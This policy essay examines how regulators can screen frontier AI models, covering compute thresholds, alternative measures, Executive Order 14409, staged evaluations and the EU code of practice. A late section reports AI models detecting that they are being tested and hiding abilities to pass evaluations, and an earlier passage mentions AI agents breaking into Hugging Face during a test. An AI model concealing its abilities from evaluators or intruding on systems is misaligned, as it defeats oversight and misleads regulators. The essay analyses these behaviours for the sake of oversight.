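Effective compute is an attempt to repair the compute measure instead of replacing it. The idea is to ask how much computation a model would have needed with the methods of some reference year:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain since the reference year

DeepSeek-V3, the model underneath R1, took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train and came out 21 months after GPT-4. If algorithms improved threefold a year over that time, they became about 6.8 times as efficient, and V3's effective compute is 2.3 × 10^25 operations at March 2023 efficiency, well above the EU's threshold. At Gundlach's rate, a factor of 1.6 a year, it would be 7.5 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year, it would be 1.9 × 10^26, which is above California's threshold as well. All three rates come from serious attempts to measure the same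 thing, so a law that used effective compute could not let companies choose the rate.

Regulators could set a rate themselves, but applying it to every model released in a given year would amount to lowering the ordinary threshold on a schedule. At a rate of threefold a year, a threshold of 10^25 effective operations would have equaled about 1.5 × 10^24 ordinary operations by the time of V3. Such a schedule may be a good idea, but it would not distinguish efficient developers from wasteful ones, and making that distinction is the main attraction of effective compute.

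Adjusting a model's training compute for better training methods requires measuring each developer's methods, for example by training small models with the old and new methods and comparing how much compute each needs to reach the same loss. The developer would have to reveal its most valuable secrets to whoever checked the result. The results from small models might also be wrong for a large run, since some improvements help far more at large scale.

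Reinforcement learning makes the adjustment even harder. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training for OpenAI's o1 used less than 10 percent as much compute as the pre-training of GPT-4o, yet it produced a large gain in ability. Each operation of reasoning training therefore improved ability much more than an operation of pre-training did. Epoch AI warns that if this remains true as developers do more reasoning training, the sum of the two will become a steadily worse guide to ability. A good measure of effective compute would weight each kind of operation separately, but there is no agreed set of weights.

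#### Measuring loss directly

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a more direct measure, pre-training loss. He published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and suggested that developers adopt common limits based partly on loss, and not cross them until they could better understand and monitor their models. That would be closer to a conditional cap than to a screening threshold, but a regulator could also use loss to decide which models to examine. Loss reflects better algorithms automatically, because a model trained with better methods has a lower loss for the same compute.

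Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's figures show how much it misses as a result. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and was far more capable. A filter based on loss would have treated the two models almost the same.

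Comparing companies is also difficult, because loss depends on the test text and on how a model divides it into tokens. Under the scaling law that Kaplan and his colleagues found in 2020, a loss just 5 percent lower corresponds to about 2.8 times as much compute, and a company could change its loss by that much by choosing slightly different text. A regulator could give every company the same secret text and correct for how each model divides it into tokens, which would make loss a reasonable check on pre-training. Loss would still be too limited a measure of the finished model to be the only filter.

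Effective compute is therefore more useful for setting a threshold than for applying it. Officials can use estimates of algorithmic progress to decide how far to lower the threshold each year, since an error of a factor of two is tolerable in that decision. Developers would then only have to count ordinary operations.

### Number of users

The number of users seems like a natural measure because the EU's rule for online platforms uses it. More people depend on a popular model, so a fault in it does more damage. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with user numbers to catch the most widely used models.

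The number of users fails as a first filter for large-scale harm because every model has none on the day before its release, when an examination would do the most good. A model may also cause harm while it has very few users. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test, and the general public was not using them. A person who wants help with a weapon needs only one copy of a model. The developer of a model with published weights may have no count to report, because it cannot see who runs a downloaded copy or passes it on.

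*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* contrasts these two types of threshold, one based on the cost of computation and the other on a model's effects, measured in users. It does not recommend one type for every purpose, but advises lawmakers to decide first what a rule should achieve. It mentions disclosure, third-party assessment and the reporting of adverse events as duties that a threshold might trigger. The advice is sensible because different duties call for different measures. The number of users can't determine which models need an outside assessment before release, because it isn't known until afterward. It is a good basis for requiring incident reporting, which mostly concerns what happens after release.

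The report also supports letting lawmakers replace a measure, not only change its level. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), its comments on the draft, the Institute for Law & AI agreed and warned that numerical thresholds are particularly likely to become obsolete, partly because of distillation. The final report contains some evidence for the warning. Its eight examples of frontier models in March 2025 include DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 3.3, which both took fewer than 10^25 operations to train. At least a quarter of the models that California's experts considered most capable would therefore have fallen below the European threshold, and below the higher one that California adopted six months later.

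### The developer's revenue and research spending

Revenue is the easiest of these numbers to check, since companies already report it to tax authorities and investors, but it is the least informative about a model. A company earns most of its money from a model after releasing it, so last year's revenue reflects how well earlier products sold. A laboratory that gives its models away may have no revenue.

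Research spending is a better measure, because a developer has to pay for chips and staff before it has a capable model. It also includes failed experiments and the search for better algorithms, which a compute total leaves out. Its weakness is that companies can count it in different ways. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) treats cost as a promising measure for regulators, but one that needs clear rules about what to include. Suppose a company buys $1.2 billion worth of chips, expects to use them for four years, and uses them half the time to serve customers. It could count either the full $1.2 billion as research spending this year or only $150 million. A $1 billion cutoff would cover the company under the first method but not the second.

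#### Regulating developers instead of models

Dean Ball, a policy writer, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, argued in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment that regulation of frontier AI should focus on the companies that develop it. Ball was already sceptical of compute as a measure. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that pressures at both ends of the industry undermine thresholds, including the pressure on start-ups, academics and most Chinese companies to do more with less compute.

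Regulating the developer rather than each model has several advantages. Many of the duties in existing laws concern the company. A laboratory has one security system and one set of procedures for handling incidents, and often the same staff test all its models, so it makes little sense for those duties to depend on each model's training compute. Regulating the company also solves some of the problems with counting compute, because it no longer matters much whether the developer distilled a small model from a large one, or whether a lost week of training belongs in the total. Models that the company uses only internally come under the same rules as the ones it sells.

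The voluntary White House Accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 already works this way. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year. A committee of each company's board is also meant to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance, and none of these steps requires counting operations.

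However, a filter on companies can miss a small firm with a powerful model. A company could do a 10^26 run and still spend far less than $1 billion a year. At $2 per chip-hour, DeepSeek's chip time for V3 cost only about $5.6 million. Its whole research budget must have been much larger, but a spending cutoff low enough to be sure of catching the next such company would also catch many firms with nothing dangerous to examine. Regulators can't assume that a small firm will be more careful, since it may have fewer people working on security and more to gain from a risky release.

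Joshua Achiam and Yo Shavit, who have both worked at OpenAI, disagreed publicly in June 2026 about the reliance on training compute. Achiam criticised it, and Shavit defended it as a protection for smaller models. A developer that keeps well below a compute threshold knows in advance that the duties will not apply, however popular or successful its model becomes. With a filter based on users or benchmark scores, the duties can begin to apply because the model succeeds. A filter based on the company protects small companies, but it may not protect a small translation model released by a very large one.

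That protection is only worth having if the models it covers are mostly harmless. This is still a safe assumption for models trained with 10^22 operations, which vastly outnumber the rest, but it is much less safe for an efficient model trained with 5 × 10^24. Achiam's criticism is therefore strongest against thresholds near the frontier, and Shavit's defence is most convincing for the thousands of models far below it.

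### Executive Order 14409

In June 2026, the US government adopted a filter that does not mention compute. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 after Anthropic's Mythos model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, makes that determination after consulting other officials.

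The rest is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development meets the standard. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners. The order bars using this section to authorize mandatory licensing or approval. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) still considers the section the most consequential part of the order for AI developers.

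#### What it gains in accuracy

A test of cyber ability measures danger much more directly than a count of operations does. It would flag an efficient model that can write working attack code, but not a huge one that can't. Because the test measures what the model does, better algorithms don't erode it the way they erode a compute threshold. Keeping the questions secret stops developers from training a model on the answers and adversaries from learning which attacks the government can detect.

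But the test covers only cyber ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon and was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. More important for the comparison with compute, the order lets developers decide which of their models take the test. The classified test is therefore a second step, after the company's decision to come forward, and however accurate it is, it cannot catch models that nobody submits. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that major developers could decline to take part, which would leave gaps in coverage.

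#### What it loses

With a compute threshold, a company can work out from its budget whether a model will cross the line before it buys any chips. By contrast, Trump's new AI executive order does not define a covered frontier model, and the threshold for being one is part of a classified process. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, expects participating companies to learn their own models' scores. Smaller companies and outside researchers will have no way to know what the threshold is or whether officials apply it consistently.

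The administration finished the framework by early August but had not published it by 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies had to release the results or say who had taken part. The public learned that OpenAI had submitted Astra when its chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned it. Without a list of the models tested and the outcomes, nobody outside can estimate how many false positives or misses this filter produces.

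Secrecy also makes release dates harder to plan. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider allowing for the 30 days when they schedule releases. Before doing that, a company would want to know whether its model is likely to qualify, and it can find out only by asking the government. The government can also change the level without telling anyone who has not asked.

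Contesting a decision is harder still, because the order creates no rights that a company could enforce in court and describes no procedure for objecting to the NSA's determination. Europe's right to rebut is flawed, but it at least gives a provider somewhere to send its arguments. An American developer's main protection is that it can refuse to take part, though refusing may harm its business. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes the first two months as a period of informal pressure, during which the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days. In Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use the selection of trusted partners against companies in conflict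 with the administration. Anthropic was already in court over the Defense Department's decision to label it a supply chain risk.

These losses fall unevenly. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the secrecy favours the large companies that have seen the rules, since officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A small developer can ignore a voluntary framework without penalty, so for now the disadvantage is mostly a lack of information. It would be much more serious if Congress made the review compulsory and kept the standard secret.

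Most of the secrecy is avoidable. De Mooy points to export controls, under which the government has long published technical limits, such as the length of encryption keys or the speed of processors, while keeping its assessment methods classified. She suggests doing the same for AI. A public screen based on computing or capability would tell developers whether to expect a review, and the tests used in the review would be secret. If the public screen were a compute threshold, a developer would know before training began that the NSA would want to see the model, and the NSA would no longer have to wait for the developer to ask.

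## Closer examination in stages above the cutoff

A regulator still has to find out which of the flagged models are dangerous, whatever measure it used to flag them. Examining every one thoroughly would be expensive, so most proposals start with cheap tests and reserve costly ones for models that still look worrying.

The table sets out a typical sequence. No law follows it exactly, though the European rules come closest.

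| Stage | Models that enter it | What the developer does | What comes out | What ends the extra duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cutoff | All general-purpose models | Estimates training compute | A list of large models | A total below the cutoff |
| Notification and basic security | Models above the cutoff | Tells the regulator and guards the weights | A known model with a responsible owner | Good evidence that the model is harmless |
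| Short capability tests | Notified models, including unfinished ones | Runs automated tests in hazardous fields | A rough score in each field | Scores far below any dangerous level |
| Full evaluation | Models with worrying scores | Has experts spend weeks trying to draw out dangerous abilities | A finding on each capability threshold | No threshold crossed, with a margin for error |
| Matched safeguards | Models above a capability threshold | Adds the safeguards set for that threshold | A decision to release, restrict or hold back | New tests showing that the safeguards are unnecessary |

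If a developer could not leave the sequence of stages, its compute total would still determine its regulatory burden, whatever the tests found. European providers can try to leave at the second stage by contesting the presumption of systemic risk.

### What a second test does to the errors

In the invented example, 20 of 1,000 models are dangerous. The higher compute cutoff flags 18 of them, along with 49 harmless models. Suppose the regulator then gives all 67 a second test that flags 90 percent of dangerous models (its sensitivity) and clears 95 percent of harmless ones (its specificity). The test would flag about 16 of the 18 dangerous models and about 2.5 of the 49 harmless ones.

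| | Dangerous models still flagged | Harmless models still flagged | Positive predictive value | Overall sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cutoff alone | 18 | 49 | 27% | 90% |
| Cutoff and a second test | 16.2 | 2.5 | 87% | 81% |
| Cutoff and two such tests | 14.6 | 0.1 | 99% | 73% |

The second test makes a flag far more informative, but it also clears two of the dangerous models that the cutoff had caught. When a model must fail both tests to stay flagged, the general rule is:

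overall sensitivity = sensitivity of test 1 × sensitivity of test 2

overall specificity = 1 − (1 − specificity of test 1) × (1 − specificity of test 2)

Here the overall sensitivity is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, and the overall specificity is 1 − 0.05 × 0.05, or 99.75 percent.

The rule assumes that the two tests err independently, meaning that the second test is as likely to misclassify a dangerous model above the cutoff as one below it, and likewise for harmless models. This may well be false, because a large harmless model can often answer many chemistry questions, so it may look dangerous in a chemistry test for the same reason that it crossed the cutoff. If the second test wrongly flagged 20 percent of the 49 harmless models instead of 5 percent, about 10 would remain flagged and the positive predictive value would be 62 percent.

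Later stages can remove false positives, but they can't recover models that the cutoff missed. The 2 dangerous models below the cutoff never reach the evaluators, so even a perfect second test would leave overall sensitivity at 90 percent.

Adding another test does not always improve the screening. The second test spares about 47 harmless models unnecessary safeguards but leaves 1.8 dangerous models without safeguards. That is worthwhile unless leaving a dangerous model without safeguards is more than about 26 times as bad as requiring them for a harmless one. A third test of the same quality would spare only 2.3 more harmless models and miss another 1.6 dangerous ones. It would be worthwhile only if a miss were less than about 1.4 times as bad as an unnecessary set of safeguards, and few people worried about large-scale harm would accept that ratio.

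Passing the second test is also weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Of the 48 models that pass, 1.8 are dangerous, or about 1 in 27, compared with about 1 in 470 among the 933 models that the cutoff never flagged. A developer whose model passes can reasonably argue for dropping the expensive precautions, but the regulator still has good reason to require it to report incidents.

### Short tests before full ones

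Short capability tests are meant to save evaluators time by reducing the number of models that need a full evaluation. Any model with a doubtful result should therefore go on to full evaluation, even if many of these models turn out to be harmless.

Suppose a short automated test has 98 percent sensitivity but only 70 percent specificity. Applied to the 67 flagged models, it leaves 17.6 dangerous and 14.7 harmless ones, so about 32 models need the full evaluation instead of 67. If the full evaluation has the same error rates as the second test above, it flags 15.9 dangerous models and 0.7 harmless ones. Adding the short test therefore misses about a third of one dangerous model on average.

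The regulator could use the time it saves to lower the compute cutoff. In the example, the lower cutoff flags 215 models, of which about 77 would remain after the short test. With slightly more staff than 67 full evaluations require, the regulator could fully evaluate all the remaining models and find 16.8 of the 20 dangerous ones, more than it would have found by fully evaluating all 67 models above the higher cutoff. Adding a short test therefore weakens the argument that a low threshold must overwhelm the regulator, though developers would still have to run 215 of these tests.

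### A second route for models below the cutoff

A regulator can examine a model because of its compute total or some other sign of danger, just as a patient with unexplained bleeding can see a doctor without waiting for a screening kit. This is testing in parallel, because either sign is enough for the model to be examined.

If the second route catches half of the dangerous models that the cutoff misses, it finds 1 of the 2 in the example. First-stage sensitivity rises from 18 in 20 to 19 in 20, or 95 percent. The rule for parallel tests multiplies the shares missed:

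combined sensitivity = 1 − (1 − sensitivity of route 1) × (1 − sensitivity of route 2)

With these numbers, it is 1 − 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.95. After the second test, overall sensitivity would be 85.5 percent instead of 81 percent.

The second route can also produce false positives. If it wrongly picked out 1 percent of the 931 harmless models below the cutoff, it would add about 9 needless examinations. Lowering the cutoff would also catch one additional dangerous model, but it would add 147 needless examinations. A targeted search therefore leads to far fewer needless examinations if officials know what to look for.

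The EU can designate models individually, which the European Commission's *Recital 111* describes as a complement to the compute threshold. Under its published procedure, the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a formal alert from its scientific panel. It must base the decision on the criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act, and it can update those criteria without a new law.

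Annex XIII lists the model's size, the quality and amount of its training data, its training compute, its types of input and output, its benchmark results and autonomy, and its reach among businesses and other users. A model like DeepSeek's R1 would be a plausible candidate because of its size, benchmark results and how quickly it became popular.

The route depends on somebody noticing the model. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026) reports that the scientific panel has 60 independent experts and has held its first meeting. The Commission has also set up tools for complaints and whistleblowers, and a channel for companies that build products on other firms' models. All of these could produce leads, although they are meant for reporting suspected breaches of the Act.

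Somebody also has to follow the field closely enough to recognise a lead. In July 2025, the independent experts who drafted the safety part of the EU's code of practice doubted that the AI Office could do this. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they wrote that urgent deadlines took up the staff's time and that nobody was assigned to monitor frontier AI. They proposed a foresight unit of technical experts to do this monitoring.

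Even an attentive office would mostly find models after release, through benchmark scores and growing popularity, which is too late if the developer has published the weights. A model that a company uses only internally may show no outward signs. A route that finds half of the missed models may therefore prevent much less than half of the harm.

### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung assign a different role to each of three thresholds. A compute threshold is the initial filter. A capability threshold triggers further safeguards, including quick ones such as a pause. A risk threshold limits how likely and how severe harm may be, and they would use it mainly to set the capability thresholds.

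Other industries already have risk thresholds. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. To use such a limit for AI, analysts would choose an acceptable level of risk, trace how a model could lead to harm, and work out how capable the model would have to be to exceed that level.

Suppose the limit is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a model makes a deadly biological attack succeed. If analysts expect one group a year to use the model in an attempt, the model crosses the capability threshold when it raises that group's chance of success by more than 0.1 percentage points. If safeguards would turn away nine in ten such groups, the threshold rises to 1 percentage point. But nobody knows how many groups will try, and a tenfold error in that estimate causes a tenfold error in the threshold.

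Koessler and her co-authors want risk estimates to inform decisions, not settle them. They see some value in setting a risk limit before a model is built, because a company that has already built one has a strong incentive to find its risk acceptable. But a fixed limit also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. They also criticise companies for asking mostly whether a capability could lead to disaster and neglecting how likely that is, which can make capability thresholds too strict.

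According to the Frontier Model Forum, most developers' own safety frameworks use capability thresholds. The Forum regards these as a compromise between compute, which is easy to measure, and risk, which is what people care about. It also describes a newer approach that starts from particular disasters and tests whether a model would enable any that would otherwise be impossible.

### The EU code of practice

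The EU's code of practice is the most detailed working version of this sequence. Companies that sign it must write a safety framework and choose "trigger points" at which they will run light, often automated, evaluations. Possible triggers include training compute, elapsed time, stages of development, and wider user access. Poor results should lead to a broader or deeper assessment.

Every signatory must complete the full assessment before putting the model on the EU market, even after good results. The company identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the company adds safeguards and starts again. It must always consider the Commission's four main risks, which include weapons and harmful manipulation.

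For each of these four, the company defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one above the model's current level, and states in advance which safeguards each tier would require. It must leave a margin in case its tests underestimated the model. If the risk is still unacceptable, it has to hold the model back, restrict it or withdraw it. Heim and Koessler hoped in 2024 that the code would link test results to safeguards in this way. The link largely answers the worry that Europe's duty to mitigate would depend on compute alone.

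#### Ways out

The code also reduces the duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. The model must score at most negligibly higher than the older one on short tests of general and hazardous abilities, and the company must know of no other reason to expect more risk. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains three sizes of Claude at once. If the company can show that Opus, the largest, is safe, and it applies similar safeguards to Sonnet, it has much less to prove about Sonnet.

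The developer of such a model doesn't need to use outside evaluators or publish a summary of its report. If the older model later turns out not to be safe, the developer has six months to find another model for comparison or complete the steps it skipped. A separate exemption lifts the security duties for any model less capable than one whose weights are already public, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

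These are sensible ways for the many unremarkable models above 10^25 operations to avoid closer examination. But a comparison model that was on the market before the code appeared in July 2025 need not have passed a full assessment. The company must only have enough information about it and no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable, which is a much weaker condition than having tested it. A small developer may also struggle to find a comparison model, because it rarely knows enough about other companies' models.

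#### What the regulator sees, and when

The company must finish its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. It must give the AI Office a full report on the model by the day of release. If the office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can deliver that report up to 15 business days later, provided it has sent a shorter one explaining why the risks are acceptable. The office may therefore receive the complete test results three weeks after release. This delay is tolerable if the model runs on the company's own servers, because the company can withdraw it, but not if the weights have been published.

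The code's drafters assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. They warned that the 10^25 threshold would soon cover many more models than the few highly advanced ones the examination was designed for. They asked the Commission to raise or supplement the threshold and to give providers a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption.

Signing is voluntary. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed. Elon Musk's company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta has not signed.

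### Compute as a timetable for testing

Companies used compute to schedule tests before any law required them to. Anthropic's first framework, in 2023, called for tests of dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training. OpenAI's first framework used a twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's, in 2024, aimed for sixfold. All three companies have since rewritten their frameworks, but the code's trigger points are based on the same idea.

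Suppose a company has tested a model trained with 10^25 operations and begins a run of 10^27 with the same methods. If it tests each time compute quadruples, it would stop at 4 × 10^25, 1.6 × 10^26 and 6.4 × 10^26 operations, and test again at the end. If it tests each time compute doubles, it would stop six times before the end. Shorter intervals make it less likely that a dangerous ability will develop unnoticed between tests, but each test takes time and staff.

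This use of compute avoids some of the problems of a legal cutoff. The company compares the new model only with its own earlier one, so it doesn't matter if another developer's methods are three times as efficient. It can also adjust for improvements in its own algorithms without disclosing them. Post-training can still add abilities with very little compute, so Anthropic and Google also scheduled tests about every three months.

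### How far to trust the evaluations

A filter is no more useful than the examination that follows it. If the second test in the example were no better than tossing a coin, it would clear 9 of the 18 dangerous models and about half of the harmless ones. Of the models still flagged, 27 percent would be dangerous, the same share as before the test. The regulator would have been better off without the test, because it would have learned nothing and given dangerous models official clearance.

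Real capability evaluations are much better than that, but nobody has measured their sensitivity, and there are three reasons to think it is lower than desirable.

#### Models that recognise a test

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, to which 100 experts contributed, warns that testing before release is getting harder because models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) quotes the report's chair as saying that some worries of this kind had been "only theoretical until this year".

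In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models recognise tests by showing them a mixture of tests and ordinary conversations. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently in it, but one that hid an ability during tests would pass, and its developer might honestly report that it was safe.

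Suppose a third of the dangerous models in the example hid their abilities well enough to pass the second test. That test's sensitivity would fall from 90 to 60 percent, and overall sensitivity from 81 to 54 percent. Positive predictive value would fall only from 87 to about 82 percent. A regulator that checked only the models its evaluators had flagged would find most of them dangerous and conclude that the tests worked well.

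The code requires companies to use the best available techniques to minimise this kind of deception. Evaluators should get suitable access to the model's written reasoning and internal calculations, and to a version with as few safeguards as possible. These measures should help, though a model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal why it acted as it did.

#### Abilities that testers fail to draw out

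Testers can also miss an ability through their own mistakes, such as giving the model poor instructions or the wrong tools. The code requires them to be at least as good at getting results from the model as the people who might misuse it, and to test it with the tools that customers will use. It describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained the larger one to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, as an attacker might, and reported that even this version did not reach the "High" level in its framework. Such a result is much more reassuring than a low score on the ordinary model, but getting it takes more work, and an attacker has years to find something the company missed.

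Someone also has to decide when to stop testing a model. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that companies decide this, and what counts as safe or conclusive, without having to disclose that these are decisions. She proposes a public classification of such choices that would make them visible without dictating them. A regulator could then at least see that one company stopped testing after a week and another after two months, rather than only that both models passed.

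A good result also goes out of date. American guidelines let most people wait ten years after a clear colonoscopy, but a model can gain new abilities within months. Signatories must therefore reassess a model when its abilities materially change and, with some exceptions, update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. If a model's weights are published, other people can modify it without telling the developer.

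#### Too few evaluators

The code's drafters wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. Repeating the full evaluation of all 67 flagged models in the example would take a year's work from about 120 people, if a team of five spent 20 working days on each of the four main risks for each model. If a short test cut the number of models to 32, it would take about 59 people.

Companies do most of the testing themselves, and the code requires outside evaluators to take part. But a company that looks early for qualified evaluators and finds none can proceed without them if it accounts for the added uncertainty. The shortage of evaluators therefore removes the independent check when demand for it is highest. California's proposal for independent testing would draw on the same small group of people, as would Hungary's suggestion, which Martino Lena mentions, of placing EU safety teams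 inside the leading companies.

When the results are unclear, a company can treat the model as dangerous until it knows more. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for biological weapons. Suppose that, in the example, this approach raised the second test's sensitivity from 90 to 95 percent and lowered its specificity from 95 to 80 percent. The regulator would catch about one more dangerous model, and about seven more harmless ones would have unnecessary safeguards. That is a far better trade-off than lowering the compute cutoff for the same gain, although safeguards can cost a developer more than an examination.
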